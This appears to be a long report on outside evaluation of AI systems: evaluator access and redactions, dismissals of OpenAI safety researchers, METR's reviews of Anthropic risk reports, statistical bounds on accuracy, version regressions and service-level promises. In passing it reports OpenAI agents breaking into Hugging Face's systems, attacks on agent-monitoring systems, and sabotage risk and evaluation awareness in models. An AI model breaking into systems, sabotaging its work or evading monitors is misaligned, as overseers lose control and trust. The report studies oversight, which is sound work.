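A right to block publication can bias the published record even if nobody changes a word of the reports. Suppose the support assistant has a serious fault, and a competent laboratory has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company hires one laboratory and must publish its report, the shop owner has a 30% chance of reading a clean one. If the company can suppress reports and hires up to three laboratories, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, provided the laboratories miss the fault independently. The owner would see only the clean report, and every statement in it could be true.

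METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the test. METR said that both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

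METR's later agreements gave it more freedom. Under its October terms with Anthropic, it can publicly question a redaction without revealing what the company removed. Apollo can similarly explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark that turns out to be wrong, but it also keeps an employee's account of a problem private if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't establish it another way.

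Even when an evaluator can publish its conclusions freely, redactions can stop others from checking them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November analysis of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. It did not change METR's overall conclusions, but it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

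Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but it is hard for outsiders to test because only Anthropic and METR know what the redacted passages contain.

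### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on the company's employees feeling safe talking to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

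In a statement that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the researchers had published.

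The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

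The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published what it alleges the three did, possibly for legal reasons, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may decide to tell evaluators less. Written rules would reduce this problem. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

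### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have sometimes agreed with a developer's conclusion and still found weaknesses in the argument. Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work or its overseers, and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought some of the claims behind it were weakly supported. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had trouble telling which claims those were.

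In May METR was more critical of another Anthropic report. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of people who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

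METR did not show that the risk was high. It showed that the evidence did not establish that the risk was low.

In its November review of the same section in Anthropic's August 2026 report, METR found a difference between the public version and the private version, which it also had. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

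METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was therefore not false, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean something clearly lower. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, which nobody could have found out without access to the private version.

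Evaluators with access to internal systems have also found vulnerabilities that the developer had not known about and could then fix. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found more.

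These examples come mostly from METR's own publications, and METR had unusual access in each case, so they probably show outside review at its best. They are good evidence that a capable evaluator with private information can find important things, but we can infer much less from them about what a typical outside evaluation adds.

### What evaluators lose when access is voluntary

Many evaluators get very little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Short tests are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a thousand, and an evaluator can run 300 tasks a week. The chance of seeing at least one case in a week is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Over four weeks and 1,200 tasks, the chance would rise to about 70%.

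More time also helps an evaluator repair faulty tests and try better prompts. If outsiders get access only after release, usage limits may keep them from running a test enough times to get a reliable result. Before release, developers often let outsiders send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

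The need to keep a developer's goodwill can also influence what an evaluator writes, as METR has acknowledged. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to private information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether any company besides these four took part and then left.

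METR gave companies this option to withdraw quietly partly because its work depends on good relationships with them. For the same reason, it objected to redactions only when it had relatively strong grounds, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

It is reasonable for an evaluator to leave out claims it can't defend, but one in this position may hold unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. Each omission could then be justifiable even though the report as a whole was more favorable than the evidence supports. METR stands by its conclusions and wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It deserves credit for disclosing these choices, since other evaluators may make similar ones without mentioning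 them.

### Proposed standards

AEF-1, a 2025 standard, sets minimum conditions for an independent outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, the evaluator must at least be able to send the system open-ended queries, and ideally have access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore, enough time to be thorough, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results. A developer's legal right to approve the report is hard to reconcile with that freedom, even if the developer uses it only to protect secrets.

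AEF-1 sets a minimum for a single evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while those at the higher levels rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

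- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of the proposal, in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for advanced AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

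METR's access at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, although the redactions in its November report show how much private information an auditor may see but be unable to share.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look critically at how much auditing the paper recommends, but less of a reason to doubt its account of what auditors need.

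### Which duties are binding

Most of the present duties leave developers with a good deal of choice.

| Duty | Does it bind developers? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No, it is voluntary | Companies that signed are to have independent evaluations |
| EU code of practice | Only those that sign it | "Appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators |
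| California's SB 813 (September 2026) | No, it regulates evaluators | Evaluators that want official status must show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California's AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 (July 2026) | Yes, large frontier developers | A yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028 |

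Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations when they signed the White House Accord, UA.News reports. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. If a company also pays the evaluator it chooses, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat, and it would be sensible to add independent re-checks.

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act binds them whether or not they sign. The code defines "appropriate" access only loosely, as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a meaning for each phrase. Best practice would be the ability to query the model, with minimal information about it. The state of the art would add limited access to the model's internals and substantial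 information, and the more innovative option would be full access to both the internals and the information. Because this is only a proposal, a signatory could defend a narrower reading.

California's SB 813 creates an official status for independent verification organisations, which check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They will need the state's designation by 2028. The law may help buyers identify a qualified evaluator, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it doesn't require any developer to use one.

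Illinois is the exception because large frontier developers there must undergo an audit. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would go further and require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators, which takes at least part of the choice away from developers.

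Nearly all of this concerns catastrophic risk, so it would not help the shop owner who wants to know whether the support assistant is 97% accurate. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluation should also cover AI products in ordinary use, in proportion to the harm they could do. They would tie each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users. If the support company replaced its model or started serving a different kind of shop, somebody would have to review the finding before anyone relied on it again. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusions expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold.

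## How to get from a measured average to a minimum

Suppose a laboratory with full access and no stake in the outcome confirms that the support company's assistant answered 970 of 1,000 questions correctly. The company wants to tell shops the least they can expect. A statistician can easily calculate a minimum from this result, but only for the average success rate on questions like those in the test. A shop may care more about its hardest questions, a whole day without a mistake, or the questions its own customers ask.

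### What 970 correct answers support

The calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar ones. Let p be the assistant's success rate on the whole supply. The test result makes some values of p implausible, though it doesn't determine p exactly. If p were 94%, for example, the assistant would get 970 or more right in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

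The exact binomial method looks for the value of p at which a result as good as 970 would have a chance of exactly 5%:

P(970 or more correct) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k) = 0.05, summing over k from 970 to 1,000

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the assistant gets right. The solution is p ≈ 0.9595, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 96%. If evaluators repeated the procedure many times with fresh questions, the bound would exceed the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions.

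This is a bound on the average, so individual answers, users and days can be much worse without violating it. Suppose the true accuracy is 97% and a shop gets 20 questions a day. On 46% of days there is at least one mistake, so that day's accuracy is 95% or lower. On about one day in eight there are two or more, so it is 90% or lower.

### The worst kind of question

An assistant can average 97% by getting 97% of every kind of question right. It can also average 97% by getting everything right except questions about gift cards, which make up 3% of the test and which it always gets wrong. A larger test would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't show which of these two assistants the company has.

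The evaluator has to score each kind of question separately, so the samples can be small. If the test contains 30 gift-card questions and the assistant gets them all right, the lower bound for that group is only about 90.5%, because an assistant with that success rate would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Checking more groups also makes it more likely that at least one bound is too high. With ten groups, the evaluator can keep the overall error rate at 5% by allowing only 0.5% for each. A perfect score on 100 questions then supports a minimum of 94.8%, compared with 97.0% if the group were allowed the full 5%.

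The smallest group is a single prompt, run repeatedly. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt, starting with a range of possible rates and narrowing it after every run. If all rates are equally likely at the start, one pass in one run gives only a 19% probability that the true pass rate is above 90%. Ten passes in ten runs raise that probability to 69%.

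The researchers used this method to compare two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, on the 80 opening prompts of MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. In a single run, GPT-4o mini gave the preferred answer on 41 prompts, which looks like a tie. After 50 runs per prompt, the best estimate was that GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on only 23 prompts. GPT-4.1 nano had a similar advantage on about 20 others, so the two models were good at different things. Part of the drop from 41 to 23 comes from the stricter standard, since a single run counts every win, including lucky ones.

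On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, a model passed 17 of 27 in one run, but only about 6 seemed to have a pass rate above 90%. A single run can also be misleading about which tasks an agent usually fails. In a simulation of household tasks, an agent failed 4 of 15 tasks in one run, but it solved 2 of those 4 in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

To avoid asking every question many times, Kher and colleagues chose each new prompt according to where another run should reduce the uncertainty most. This reduced the number of runs by 43% to 44% on the two agent benchmarks and by more than half on MT-Bench. At their chosen threshold, it helped little on a test of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time. Still, they estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the 100 requests less than 2% of the time.

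Customers also ask the same thing in different words. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the gap in scores between the best and worst of four prompt wordings for ten small open-weight models. On a test of whether a film review is positive, the gap was 2.8 points for Qwen-2.5-3B and 50 points for the larger Mistral-7B. Larger models were not reliably more stable. All ten models have fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the gaps may be smaller for the models companies now use in products. The developer of a customer-facing assistant can still report the score for the worst wording as well as the average.

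### A run of successes

If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 right answers in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. To raise that chance to 95%, the assistant would need a success rate of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%, on each answer. Long agent tasks are demanding because one wrong step out of twenty can spoil the result.

The figure of 54% depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose 97% of customers get only right answers and the other 3% get only wrong ones. The average is still 97%, but the share of customers who get 20 right answers in a row rises from 54% to 97%. An evaluator can't work out the chance of a run without mistakes from the average alone and has to test whole conversations or tasks.

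### One user's mix of questions

The assistant's accuracy at a shop depends on what the customers ask. Suppose the test had 800 questions about deliveries, of which the assistant got 99% right, and 200 about refunds, of which it got 89% right. It then got 792 + 178 = 970 of the 1,000 questions right, or 97%. A shop whose customers ask equally often about both can expect 94%, and one where 80% of the questions are about refunds can expect 91%. In general, a shop's expected accuracy is the sum of w × p over all kinds of question, where w is the share of the shop's questions that are of each kind and p is the assistant's success rate on that kind.

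Software engineers call this mix the operational profile. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about reliability has little meaning unless it names the users and their conditions of use. Zhao cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. The study's mixes were illustrations, not records of real use, and Zhao offers a research agenda rather than a finished method.

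Zhao's example is a support assistant that answers billing questions. The buyer would accept a named version only if the 95% upper bound on the chance of a serious failure in one billing conversation is below 2.5%. This claim specifies the customers, the unit, the severity and the standard of evidence, all of which "97% accurate" leaves out. It also needs only a small test, since 119 conversations in a row without a serious failure would be enough.

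### What a high minimum costs

The number 119 comes from a short formula. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or lower with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough successes to bring that chance down to 5%. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Minimum success rate | Successes needed with no failure |
|---|---|
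| 95% | 59 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

Each extra nine in the minimum requires about ten times as many test answers. If a person needs two minutes to check an answer, showing a minimum of 99.9% takes about 100 hours. Showing 99.999% takes about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n successes and no failures is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. The 99% upper bound is higher, at about 4.6/n.

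A good system can easily fail such a test. If the assistant's true success rate is 99.95%, it makes half as many mistakes as a 99.9% minimum allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 questions without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail no more than about once in 28,000 questions. An evaluator can plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,740 questions for a 99.9% minimum.

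The evaluator must choose the test's length and the number of failures allowed before starting. An assistant that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the test of 2,995 questions. If the company gets up to three attempts, each with new questions, the chance rises to about 14%. Extending a test until the bound looks good enough has a similar effect, unless the statistician uses a method designed for it.

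### Testing where the failures are

An evaluator can get a tight estimate from fewer questions by oversampling those the system is likely to get wrong and then correcting for the oversampling. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose gift-card questions make up 1% of real use, and the assistant gets 5% of them wrong but never fails on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so the evaluator would expect one failure in an ordinary test of 2,000 questions, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

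Now suppose the evaluator devotes half of the 2,000 questions to gift cards and sees 50 failures. Gift-card questions are 50 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/50) / 2,000, or 0.05%, which is correct. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. An ordinary test would need roughly 100,000 questions to be as precise.

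In practice the evaluator doesn't know in advance where the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to search for them. They took school mathematics problems and replaced the names and numbers with slots, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The program starts by filling the slots at random and records which versions the model gets wrong. It then makes the values that appear in failures more likely to be chosen, and repeats this ten times. A share of the questions always comes from the original random mix, so that no version is excluded.

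The failures were heavily concentrated. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The method achieved its largest reduction in runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another problem, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for an equally tight estimate. In the other cases, the reduction ranged from about 17 times to none.

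Kim and colleagues also found differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. Three models got more than 99.9% of one problem's versions right, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over a million questions, that is about 250 failures compared with 610.

The method saves runs only if failures cluster on a small part of the inputs and the evaluator can describe those inputs in a way that lets the program find the cluster. Arithmetic problems with slots are close to ideal, while customers' emails are much harder to describe. If the search misses a rare cluster, the few ordinary questions left in the mix may include no failure from it, and the estimate will look more certain than it is. The researchers also took a majority vote over several answers to each question, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic ones. They tested only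 small models, and they expect the method to work less well when a system answers only once, as a support assistant usually does.

### Where testing runs out

Ordinary testing cannot establish the highest levels of reliability because it would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for flight controls. Such software would run on average for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

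Finding and fixing faults along the way does not help enough, because each remaining fault tends to be rarer than the last and so takes longer to appear. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

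Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly in testing. A system that gets one input a month but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each one would need 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit the exception, because an evaluator can run thousands of copies at once. At 1,000 questions a second, the 3 billion failure-free answers needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion would take about 35 days to collect. But the evaluator would also need 3 billion realistic questions and a grader that makes errors less often than the assistant.

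Even a very low failure rate per answer makes a failure likely over enough answers. If each answer fails independently with probability f, the chance of at least one failure in n answers is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. An assistant that is right 99.9% of the time and answers 10,000 questions a month will almost certainly make at least one mistake that month, and about ten on average.

### Conditions for relying on a bound

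A bound from a test holds in real use only under conditions that the arithmetic cannot check:

- The company still runs the version that the evaluator tested, including its prompts, tools and filters.
- Customers ask the same kinds of question in the same proportions, or the evaluator has reweighted the results to match.
- The grading is right, or its errors are known and corrected.
- The assistant behaves in the test as it does with customers, which evaluation awareness can prevent.

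A bigger test can't make up for breaking any one of these conditions. Suppose the assistant is really right 95% of the time and the grader passes 40% of its wrong answers. The measured score will be 95% + 5% × 0.4 = 97%. The lower bound is about 96% with 1,000 questions and about 96.9% with 100,000, so the bigger test puts it even further above the true 95%.

Grading errors can be far larger than this. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but the grading program still read only the first character of each reply. Because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "First", average accuracy appeared to be 14%. Two better ways of extracting the answers gave 76% and 81%. Asking more questions would not have closed this gap, because the error came from the grading.

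The condition on inputs is easy to break because many benchmarks deliberately collect hard or unusual cases. Such cases are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often customers will meet them. Zhao recalls a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

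The binomial formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions came from 100 conversations of ten questions each, and a mistake early in a conversation often leads to more. If the correlation between answers in the same conversation is 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers then carry about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the lower bound falls from 96% to about 94%. Unlike bad grading, this problem shrinks as the evaluator adds more conversations, if the analysis accounts for the grouping.

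### When the system changes

Suppose the company updates the assistant and repeats the test with the same 1,000 questions. The new version gets 975 right. It correctly answers 25 of the 30 questions the old version got wrong, but misses 20 that the old version got right (970 + 25 − 20 = 975).

The new result supports a slightly higher minimum for the average, about 96.5%. But if the 20 broken answers are all among the test's 40 gift card questions, and the old version got all 40 right, accuracy on gift cards has fallen from 100% to 50%. A shop that sells many gift cards would be much worse off, even though the company could truthfully call the update an improvement.

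Researchers call an answer that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that flip this way, which is 20/1,000 or 2.0% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 20/970 or 2.06%. The gap between the two rates is larger when the old version got fewer items right. If it had got only 500 right and the update broke 20 of those, the rates would be 2% and 4%.

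Negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, occur even between models that are equally accurate on average. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed about 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2% of the images. Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was right. In one experiment, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

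Sheng and Lu studied updates to open language models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analyzed. Each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. They also looked for a way to predict which answers an update would break, but found none that worked for every task and update. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

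Some answers flip by chance. Suppose the assistant always gets 940 of the questions right and gets each of the other 60 right half the time. It will score about 970 every time. If the company runs the same version twice, about 15 answers will go from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Most of the 20 broken answers in the example could therefore be noise, and so could the gain from 970 to 975.

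Repeating each question helps separate real changes from chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of model versions each question ten times and found that overall gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points combined improvements on some questions with losses on others. The study is weak evidence about how common real losses are, because its counts for the Llama models are inconsistent and the number of losses for the Qwen models was no higher than chance could produce.

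A change to any part of the system can have these effects. *RAGFlip* (2026) kept the language model and replaced only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read. The new retriever missed a document the old one had found, and the answer went from right to wrong, on 19 to 33 of 6,484 questions, depending on which new retriever was used. That is at most 0.51% of the questions, but a company that promises 99.9% correct answers can get no more than 0.1% wrong.

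### Changes that customers did not ask for

A customer may not know that the system has changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. These probabilities shift even after very small changes to a model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. A change in these probabilities means that an earlier test may no longer apply, though it does not show that quality fell. They also list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

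According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in the company's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Users who had one request sent to a wrong server tended to have later requests sent there too, so some were affected much more than the average suggested. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem that users were reporting.

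In March and April 2026, three changes to the products around the model made Claude Code perform worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

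Anthropic chose to publish these accounts, so they aren't evidence that its services change more than other companies' do. They do give the support company a reason to run a fixed set of questions through the live assistant every day. The company would need several hundred answers to detect a fall from 97% to 94%. With 50 questions a day, it would notice a sudden collapse at once, but a small decline would take a week or more to detect.

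### What formal proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input without testing any of them, so it can guarantee the worst case and not only bound an average. Suppose a small program sits between the assistant and the payment system and blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. An engineer can prove that no message from the assistant will get a larger refund past that program.

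The proof holds only if the order records are correct, the company is running the program that the engineer checked, and there is no other route to the payment system. It also covers only what the engineer wrote down as the requirement. The company can prove that refunds stay within a limit, but it can only test whether its advice to customers is good, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a correct and helpful answer.

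Researchers disagree about how far this approach extends to general AI systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made one of the most ambitious attempts. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the original aim, published in early 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA wanted these guarantees to be numerical, like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

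With a gatekeeper, nobody has to prove anything about the billions of numbers inside a language model. The model can propose any action, and the gatekeeper allows only those that come with a valid proof of safety. A computer can check a finished proof quickly and reliably, even if the proof was very hard to find.

The main difficulty is the model of the world. If it leaves out some way an action can cause harm, the action may be dangerous even if the proof is flawless. Supporters can answer that aircraft engineers also rely on imperfect models and allow for their errors. But nobody could run enough tests to confirm that a model of the world is wrong less than once in a billion cases, which is the problem Butler and Finelli described. A guarantee about an open-ended assistant would also need a precise definition of harm for everything people might ask it to do.

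Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. They can do this for a small refund program. A language model doesn't meet the condition because it learned its behaviour from text, but engineers can surround it with components that do.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of its programme that would have given £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version of the method. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the cancellation as "part of a strategic pivot". In May 2026 ARIA turned the programme towards cybersecurity and tools for writing and checking proofs, citing the rapid progress of AI. The cancellation doesn't show that general guarantees are impossible, since ARIA did not give that as its reason. But it leaves the general-purpose method without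 a demonstration from this programme, and the remaining work concentrates on areas such as secure software, where engineers can state much more precisely what the system must never do.

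## How a minimum becomes a binding promise

A confidence bound or a proof can help the support company decide what minimum it could safely promise. But a shop has a claim against the company only if the company puts the minimum into a contract or is legally bound by something it has already said.

### The parts of a performance commitment

A service level agreement is the part of a contract that sets minimum levels of service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026, commits Google to keeping the service up for at least 99.5% of each month. This minimum covers availability, not the quality of the Gemini models' answers. The agreement has seven parts, and even a well-documented benchmark score supplies only some of them.

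| Part | Google's uptime promise | A well-documented benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of the month's minutes without downtime | Yes, if the report includes the marking rules |
| Threshold | 99.5%, or 95% for some models that Google offers for a shorter time | No, only the level the system reached |
| Conditions of use | Valid requests; no faults outside Google's control | Those of the test |
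| Version | Two named ways of calling the Gemini models | Yes |
| Period | Each calendar month | No, only the date of the test |
| Who measures | Google's servers count errors, and the customer sends logs with a claim | Whoever ran the test, but nobody afterwards |
| What follows a breach | A credit of 10% to 50% of the month's bill | Nothing |

The value of the promise depends on how downtime is defined. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so if 4% of requests failed all month, uptime would still be 100%. In a 30-day month, Google can have 3.6 hours of downtime before it owes anything. If the service were down for eight hours, uptime would be 98.9%, and a customer with a $10,000 bill could claim a $2,500 credit. The customer must request the credit within 30 days and has no other remedy under the agreement.

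Only errors that the server reports count as failures, so Gemini could meet the target in a month when every answer it returned was wrong.

A promise about accuracy needs the same seven parts. The support company could promise that the current version will correctly answer at least 95% of English questions about orders and refunds each month. A reviewer acceptable to both sides would check a random sample, and the company would refund the month's fee if the sample fell short.

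If that sample is small, the company can owe many refunds even when the assistant has not got worse. Suppose the assistant stays at 97% all year and the reviewer checks 100 answers a month for each shop. By chance, about 8% of the samples will fall below 95%, so with 1,000 shops the company would owe about 80 refunds a month. With 500 answers per shop, it would owe five or six. Small samples hurt the shops too. If the assistant fell to 94%, the reviewer would miss the breach about 44% of the time with 100 answers and about 20% of the time with 500.

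### What the large providers promise

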